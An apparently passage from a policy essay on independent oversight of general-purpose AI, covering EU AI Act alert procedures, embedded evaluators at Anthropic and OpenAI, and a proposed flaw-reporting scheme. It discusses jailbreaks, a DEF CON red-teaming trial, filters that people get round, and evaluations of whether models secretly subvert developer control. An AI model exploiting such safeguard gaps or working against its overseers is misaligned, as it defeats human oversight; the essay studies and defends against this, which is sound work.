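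Barrot's statement describes the text of the law more accurately than its effects. A platform notified of a post that is illegal in Germany may delete it everywhere, including in countries where it is legal. Some flaggers, such as e-Enfance, ask platforms to remove clearly illegal content from the whole service instead of blocking it only in France or Europe. e-Enfance's examples, such as intimate images and cyberbullying of children, have little to do with American political opinions, but removing a disputed political post everywhere would affect American readers.

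That is a reason to prefer national blocking for content that is legal in some countries and illegal in others. It doesn't justify accusing HateAid of coercion, because a trusted flagger cannot force a platform to remove anything. Banning HateAid's directors doesn't change how platforms respond to notices, and mainly makes it personally riskier to be a flagger.

The ban's effect depends on where a person lives. For someone who lives in Berlin, it rules out conferences and meetings with American companies and funders. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so he risked losing his home. In *Tech campaigner decries US 'punishment' after visa sanctions* (Chopra, 2026), Ahmed describes the measure as punishment for his group's work.

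The DSA has no rule against retaliation by a foreign government and no fund for people who suffer it. Its safeguards limit only what platforms and coordinators can do to flaggers and researchers.

American courts have provided more protection so far. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026, arguing that the visa policy had led researchers to cut back their work, avoid public advocacy and reconsider living in the United States. On 14 July, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated constitutional free speech protections by penalising research and advocacy "on the basis of viewpoint", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026).

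The order did not decide whether any individual visa decision was lawful, and the judge refused a separate request for broader protection against retaliation, as the Human Rights Research Center explains. The suspension alone therefore doesn't settle whether HateAid's directors can travel to the United States. In late October, the two sides were still arguing over what the order covered, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

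## Who can examine general-purpose AI models from outside today

Trusted flaggers and vetted researchers are short of money and protection under the DSA, but the companies they examine cannot withdraw their status. No outside examiner of general-purpose AI models has a comparable status. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives outsiders a few narrow roles, most of which depend on an invitation from the European Commission. The most thorough outside examinations of 2026 happened because two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to them.

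### What the AI Act requires of developers

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable models, which the Act classes as having *systemic risk*. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can add other models with equivalent capabilities.

These companies must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not require independent testing. The recitals mention "internal or independent external testing", so a company can meet the duty with its own staff. A very large platform, by contrast, must hire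 an outside auditor every year.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Article 90* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same 2026 date for the scientific panel's alerts. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission's proposed simplification package of November 2025 would delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the start of the powers over general-purpose models. It would also give the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems inside very large platforms and products that a company builds on its own model.

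### How the scientific panel raises an alert

The AI Act's scientific panel is the only group of outsiders that can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Most are academics, and others work in civil society, independent research or bodies linked to the public sector. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel.

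The warning is called a *qualified alert*. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could cover a model above the computing threshold that its developer has not reported to the Commission. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It may also include information the panel has gathered itself.

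The implementing rules require at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The panel then sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface (recital reproduced by Springlex, 2025).

Suppose a small charity finds that users can talk a popular model into giving working instructions for attacking hospital networks. The charity cannot send a qualified alert itself, but it can write to a member of the panel, who would have to persuade at least 30 colleagues to support one. The Commission could then investigate after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but Article 90 doesn't require it to investigate. A trusted flagger is in a stronger position, because a platform has to decide on its notice and reply, even if the notice is doubtful and concerns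 a less serious harm.

The bar is high because an alert could lead to an investigation of one company's main product, and a single expert might be mistaken or have an interest in a rival. But 31 signatures are a lot to collect when a risk is urgent. A better rule would let a smaller group of members send a provisional warning, which the full panel would confirm or withdraw.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists no alerts or official model evaluations. Some may still exist, since members sign confidentiality declarations and alerts are not sent publicly.

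### What the AI Office may do, and who may complain

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. The scientific panel can ask it to do so when the panel needs them for its own work. Under Article 92, the AI Office may itself evaluate a model if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer had complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

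The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out such an evaluation, and may choose them from the scientific panel. This is the strongest role for an outsider anywhere in the Act. It also avoids the main weakness of the DSA's audits, which is that platforms choose their own auditors. But the Commission never has to use this power, whereas platforms must be audited every year.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

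Article 89 gives *downstream providers*, the companies that build somebody else's model into their products, a right to complain. The complaint must identify the developer, describe the facts and explain which rule the developer has broken. A start-up with a medical app could complain that the developer of its model had withheld technical documentation, but patients using the app could not use this procedure. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, but those authorities supervise AI products, and only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

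Downstream providers may also hesitate to use their right to complain. They depend on the developer for the model and perhaps for favourable prices, and few can investigate a risk that doesn't affect their own product. Their complaints will probably concern missing paperwork more often than dangerous capabilities.

The AI Act gives outside researchers no way to apply for access to a model, its training data or the developer's test results. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a sociologist in Vienna who wants TikTok's records can apply to a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers have proposed legal access rights for AI and, separately, a shared system for reporting flaws, but neither is law.

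### The code of practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, goes further than the AI Act on outside testing. Signing it is voluntary. Companies can show that they meet their legal duties by following the Code, but those that don't sign have to show this another way.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. Signatories choose the evaluators and must give them enough access, information and time.

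A company may do without outside evaluators if it can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the process. It may also do without them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

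The exception for safer models is sensible for small updates, although the developer makes the comparison itself. The exception for developers that search for qualified testers and find none could have become a large loophole when few organisations could do the work. A leading developer would struggle to rely on it now, because several qualified groups have tested models at Anthropic and OpenAI over the past year.

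After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning if available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. This is the closest thing to an application route, but evaluators apply to the company, as researchers do for publicly accessible data under the DSA.

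Under the code, the company normally may not delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless publication would materially increase the risk. It also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules. But the company still decides who gets access, and the limits on blocking publication don't help researchers it turns away.

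Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promises on outside testing. Meta refused to sign, but it took part with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot exercise in which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates the most capable AI models, received access to each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the exercise.

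### AI services that the DSA already covers

The DSA can apply to a product that contains an AI model. If a very large platform adds a chatbot, it must account for the chatbot in its risk assessment. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, xAI's chatbot, including the spread of sexualised fake images. An auditor or a vetted researcher working on X could therefore examine Grok's effects there, but neither would be entitled to examine the underlying model for its own sake.

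ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot the Commission has designated in its own right (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land (2026). The 120 million it had reported earlier covered only ChatGPT's search feature.

ChatGPT was hard to classify as a search engine under the DSA because the legal definition seems to describe a service that returns links, while ChatGPT writes answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for a functional reading, under which a service that people use to search the web counts as a search engine even if it summarises what it finds. The Commission reached the same result in its decision.

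It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Search Engine Journal interprets the decision as covering ChatGPT itself, not only its search feature, because ChatGPT can answer questions. If the designation covered only web searches, researchers could study which news sites ChatGPT relies on before an election, but perhaps not how it responds to a teenager who mentions suicide. The wider reading fits the DSA's purpose better, since systemic risks include harm to minors and to people's well-being, and users don't separate their searches from their other conversations.

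Even on the wider reading, the DSA's route for publicly accessible data offers researchers little on ChatGPT, because conversations with it, unlike posts on X, are private unless a user shares them. Researchers would mostly have to take the slower route through the coordinator, which had produced no approvals by mid-September.

### Anthropic and METR

Until recently, developers kept formal control over what outside testers published. OpenAI's contracts, excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The company treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. It offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and promised that payment would never depend on the results.

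In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, who would work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

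The terms took time to agree. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies worried about trade secrets, and one idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two developers at once. That would stop a reviewer from carrying secrets to a rival, but it would also prevent anyone from comparing the two developers. METR now has agreements with both companies.

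Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks.

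Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories that they defined in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

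The first large test of the relationship came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

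METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

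Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research would be valuable to every competitor and could hasten the development that worries METR. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any strong evidence on this subject, so the public gets the least proof about the question where it most needs an independent answer. METR's table partly remedies this by showing readers which kinds of evidence are missing.

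For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is far broader than the categories in its October announcement. The work began two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. The next report should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

METR was able to disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR had raised the question publicly first, though the timing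 doesn't prove that it changed the company's mind.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company, each on a different subject.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
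| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

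Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most complete account of the terms of its access. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team before the work starts and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete findings.

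The most serious restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but is not allowed to publish any results about it. Ordinary researchers can test a released model through its public interface, but an embedded assessor may be the only outsider who ever sees an internal one. OpenAI is therefore barring Transluce from publishing results that other outsiders may have no way to produce.

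Apollo faces a different obstacle under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such conditions and limits publicly as essential to the deal.

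Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, and he considers Goodfire's role close to contract work. The published terms support his criticism. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

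### Who pays for the evaluators

METR can refuse companies' money because it has other funders. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is several times the €12.6 million it would take to fund two jobs at each of the EU's 90 trusted flaggers for a year. Few civil society organisations have donors on that scale, so few could match METR's independence.

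Anthropic also pays some of its evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

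Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from depending on it financially or holding its shares. A firm as large as Accenture may meet them, but it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which good relations with developers make easier. The DSA would at least require a check on whether such a firm had sold the company related services in the previous year. According to Stan, Anthropic also keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. So the evaluator that Anthropic pays may have less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no money from it.

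### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The White House later added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure them against. DSA auditors had a similar problem when platforms wrote their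 own benchmarks, but the auditors could at least refer to a binding law.

OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as a way of meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If such assessments are enough, a company can satisfy the pledge with several short studies on subjects it has agreed to, without anyone giving an overall opinion on whether it keeps its promises.

California has gone further towards binding rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to let outside evaluators in. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents.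 A report from the public is something like a notice under the Digital Services Act, but it goes to the state, and the developer has no duty to answer it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.

### Control over selection, access and publication

| Outside role | Who selects the outsider | Who can end the role | Who controls publication |
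|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted flagger (DSA) | National coordinator | The same coordinator | The flagger |
| Vetted researcher (DSA) | Coordinator in the platform's home country | The same coordinator | The researcher, except for the underlying data |
| Auditor (DSA) | The platform | The platform, by changing auditor | The platform, which must publish but may remove confidential details |
| Scientific panel (AI Act) | The Commission | The Commission | Members work under confidentiality declarations |
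| Experts who evaluate a model (AI Act) | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Evaluators after release (code of practice) | The developer | The developer | The evaluator, normally after 30 business days at most |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | The assessor, subject to redactions and other limits |
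| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | Depends on the contract |

The better voluntary agreements compare well with the DSA on publication. METR writes and publishes its own reports and can complain about redactions, whereas a DSA auditor hands its report to the platform. But the Commission receives the full DSA audit report, while none of the voluntary agreements described here gives a public authority the unredacted findings. The AI Office could still try to obtain the underlying evidence from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act.

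The arrangement's weakness is that Anthropic can end it, as the column on ending the role shows. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The access terms came out a month later, and the promise not to veto reports answers part of this criticism but does not change who can end the arrangement. Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners therefore fails on the most important point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiner after an unwelcome report.

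Gyges also objects that METR is too small and too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit, but people who understand these models well enough to examine them often know the people who build them. Disclosing these ties is a reasonable answer while the field is small, but only if someone other than the developer can judge whether a particular tie is too close.

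The private inspections and the public system draw on the same small pool of experts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also sits on the EU's scientific panel. If his team found a serious danger inside OpenAI, he would be one of the few people able to describe it to the panel, but his company's confidentiality terms might prevent him.

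## A trusted flagger scheme for flaws in AI models

Someone outside an AI company can report a dangerous flaw in a released model, but the AI Act gives them no equivalent of a trusted flagger's right to a decision. Only the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert. A scheme modelled on Article 22 of the DSA could fill this gap. Accredited organisations would send *flaw reports*, documented accounts of unsafe or unintended behaviour, and developers would have to examine them before other reports.

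| Part of the scheme | Online platforms (Article 22) | Closest equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Thing reported** | One item at a known address | A pattern of behaviour that appears in some attempts |
| **Yardstick** | EU or national law | The law for some outputs, otherwise the developer's own documents |
| **Recipient** | The platform that hosts the item | The developer, companies that build on the model, and other developers with the same flaw |
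| **Priority duty** | A faster decision, without undue delay | None in the AI Act |
| **Remedy** | Removing or blocking the item | Filtering, restricting access, retraining, or warning users |
| **Public record** | The flagger's annual report and the Commission's database | Voluntary incident databases |

### A tendency instead of an item

A platform that receives a notice about a counterfeit handbag can look at the listing and delete it, but a reported flaw in an AI model is harder to confirm because the model generates each answer anew, partly by chance. Suppose a certain prompt gets a model to explain how to attack a hospital network in 1% of attempts. A reviewer who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see a refusal and may reject the report. Even with 100 independent attempts, the reviewer would have a 37% chance of missing the flaw, and it would take about 300 to have a 95% chance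 of seeing it at least once.

A useful flaw report therefore has to include how many attempts the flagger made, how many failed and how the flagger chose the prompts. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that developers also want to know the model's version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

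The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If 300 new attempts produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1% but may not be zero. Outsiders may be unable to check even this. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that companies often change a model without users noticing, and that nobody outside the company can then reproduce the original fault.

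Repairs are also slower and less certain. Cattell and colleagues write that a developer may have to retrain the model, alter its design or redefine its purpose. A filter on the model's answers is quicker, but people may find ways round it. A flaw may also affect several companies' models, so a developer that announces a fix may show attackers what to try on the other models.

### The older system in software security

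Software companies and security researchers have spent about 30 years developing *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher who finds a security hole reports it privately, gives the company time to repair it (usually 90 days), and then publishes the details. A public catalogue lists each confirmed hole under its own number, so the product's users can check whether it affects them.

EU law now requires some of this. *Rethinking Cybersecurity Research Governance* (Rampášek and Mesarčík, 2025) explains that, under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of products with digital elements must have a disclosure policy and a public contact point. Anyone may report a vulnerability, with or without official status.

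These rules cover weaknesses that somebody could exploit, but AI models also go wrong without an attacker. For example, lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. A single mistake doesn't prove much, because everyone expects models to make some. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

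They propose a version of the software system for AI. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer publishes a *model card*, a document that states what the model is for, how well it should perform and which faults the developer doesn't plan to fix. A user who finds a violation submits the prompts and the model's answers. The developer checks whether this evidence supports the claim, and then whether the behaviour violates the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel.

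The panel is the part most worth copying, because often only the developer has complete data. Suppose a flagger reports, based on 40 CVs it chose, that a recruitment model disfavours older applicants. The developer may have confidential results from 100,000 CVs that refute or confirm the claim. A panel could examine those results without publishing them, whereas outsiders following a public argument could not tell whether the claim was right.

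### A trial at a hacking conference

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer, tested this kind of reporting in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 reports on OLMo, the institute's open language model, in two days. A panel from the institute and a partner organisation judged the reports and awarded $7,400.

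The panel sent most reports back at the first check. Many contained a single successful *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, but didn't show that the safeguards failed systematically. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then produced jailbreaks in bulk, and the panel stopped paying the $50 by the end of the first day.

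One security engineer was frustrated at first because the panel wouldn't accept single prompts as enough evidence. The $50 payments helped, but he was frustrated again when they stopped covering jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate general failures, and he ended up with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His case suggests that people can quickly learn to write good flaw reports if someone explains what is missing. A scheme that only accepted organisations with a proven record would have excluded him.

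The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the panel only the attempts that failed. An accreditation scheme should require the same kind of log.

While processing the reports, the panel also found that the event's setup had caused part of the problem. When OLMo's safety filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants couldn't see this setting. A flagger who tests a finished product may likewise blame the model for a mistake by the company that built the product, so both that company and the model's developer may need to receive the report.

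OLMo's model card implied that the model supported uses such as legal advice, but another participant showed that it readily gave legal advice that was sometimes wrong. The institute changed the card to rule out legal advice. This may warn careful users, but it didn't stop the model from answering legal questions. A developer that is allowed to set the standard for its own model can settle a complaint by lowering that standard instead of fixing the model.

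### One report for several developers

The main obstacle to reporting a flaw today is often finding out where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. They found that many researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and four did not coordinate with other organisations. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on models from several companies had to fill in a separate form for each company. There was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors.

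FLARE-AI is an open-source tool for reporting flaws in AI models that follows up a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure led by Longpre. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the questions that follow. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable report, which they can download or send to their choice of developers, security agencies and databases.

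The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the FLARE-AI tool. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for the EU's AI Office and cannot force developers to respond.

An accreditation scheme could adopt such a format and add the missing duty to reply. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that a coordination centre could distribute the reports by tag, with organisations subscribing to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, might receive every report about its Llama models, and a government agency might receive every report about cybersecurity. If a jailbreak worked on several models, the centre would also have to agree on one publication date with all the developers.

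Existing databases are a weaker public record. According to Cattell and colleagues, the AI Incident Database collects news stories about harm that has already happened, while the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) assesses open-source models. Neither gave developers a formal way to dispute an entry.

Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have to review incident databases and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they have two days to tell the AI Office about serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. There is no comparable deadline for reporting a flaw that hasn't yet caused harm, although flaws are best fixed before they do.

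An AI version of the DSA's "without undue delay" rule would need two time limits, because a single deadline would be either too short for retraining or too long for a dangerous jailbreak that a filter could block. The developer could have, say, ten working days to confirm or reject the report and put a temporary safeguard in place. It would then set a date for the lasting repair and explain any delay.

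### Protection for people who test models

Trusted flaggers mostly report material that others have posted. But to document a flaw in an AI model, a flagger usually has to provoke the behaviour, which may break the developer's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. One artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could copy existing works lost his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation.

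Their proposal has two parts. A *legal safe harbour* is a company's promise not to sue people, for example under American anti-hacking or copyright law, for testing its models in good faith. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to suspend those testers' accounts. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, delete any personal data they found and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period.

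It is hard to tell a researcher from someone who really wants the hospital attack instructions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would use its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could let suspended users appeal through a transparent process, preferably with an independent reviewer. The company should not decide alone what counts as good faith in either case, though Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves at the time.

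A company's promise cannot protect testers from criminal prosecution. This matters most for image generators, because a test that produces child sexual abuse material may be a crime whatever the tester's motive. Of the 12 reporting systems in the later survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. An AI scheme could leave these tests to the hotlines that already handle such material, if national law allowed it.

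Companies have taken some steps to protect researchers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had co-written the proposal, then made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), which noted that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for research on AI safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding bugs, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers over authorised work, and to support them if others sue, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

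The scheme is voluntary, and CyberScoop contrasts it with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic keep over outside research. In its disclosure policy, for instance, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with it.

This protection from lawsuits and bans should cover everyone who follows the rules, and accreditation should affect only whose report the developer reads first. Rampášek and Mesarčík concluded that DSA-style vetting would deter independent security researchers, who mostly need legal safety, not privileged access. They accept that some AI flaws may justify more controlled coordination, because a report can reveal confidential designs or a weakness that others could exploit on a large scale.

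### Two queues, with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows what priority can achieve. A developer receives 1,000 reports from the public, of which 2% are valid, and 50 from accredited flaggers, of which 80% are valid. Each report takes an hour to review, and no two describe the same flaw.

| | Public reports | Accredited reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | 1,000 | 50 |
| **Share that are valid** | 2% | 80% |
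| **Real flaws** | 20 | 40 |
| **Hours of review per real flaw** | 50 | 1.25 |

The small queue holds twice as many real flaws as the large one. If the developer can review 100 reports a week, it will find about six real flaws in the first week by picking reports at random, or about 41 by reading the accredited reports first and then public ones.

But a third of the real flaws, 20 in all, are in the public queue, and accreditation doesn't help the developer find them sooner. If flaggers send another 50 reports every week, the developer has time for only 50 public ones, and the last of the original 1,000 will wait 20 weeks. If flaggers send 100 a week, the developer will have no time for public reports. Some of those 20 flaws could be the most serious, found by a nurse or a teenager who used the model in a way no specialist had considered.

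The balance also depends on the share of public reports that are valid, which is 2% here. If it were 4%, both queues would hold 40 real flaws. If it were 10%, the public queue would hold 100. The accredited queue would still be quicker to search, but a developer that read only that queue would miss most of the flaws reported.

A quick first check, like the one at DEF CON, would help more than a stricter accreditation test. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each public report and keeps the 100 most promising, which include 18 of the 20 real flaws. The first check takes 50 hours and the full review takes 100, so reviewers spend about eight hours per real flaw found, instead of 50 without the first check. The developer could set aside a fixed share of its reviewers' time for public reports, so that reviewers would still get to them if accredited reports increased.

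AI could do some of the sorting. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and a smaller specialised model on security reports from HackerOne, and found that the models often accepted invalid reports. Newer models may well do better, but the developer should still have people check a sample of the rejected reports, because a wrongly rejected report may be the developer's only warning of a flaw.

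### Who decides what counts as a flaw

No law defines in general what makes an AI model's answer harmful, so the DEF CON panel had to argue about individual cases. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and some images or statements were illegal in one country and welcome in another. Developers could reject almost any report on these grounds, and activists could report any answer they disliked.

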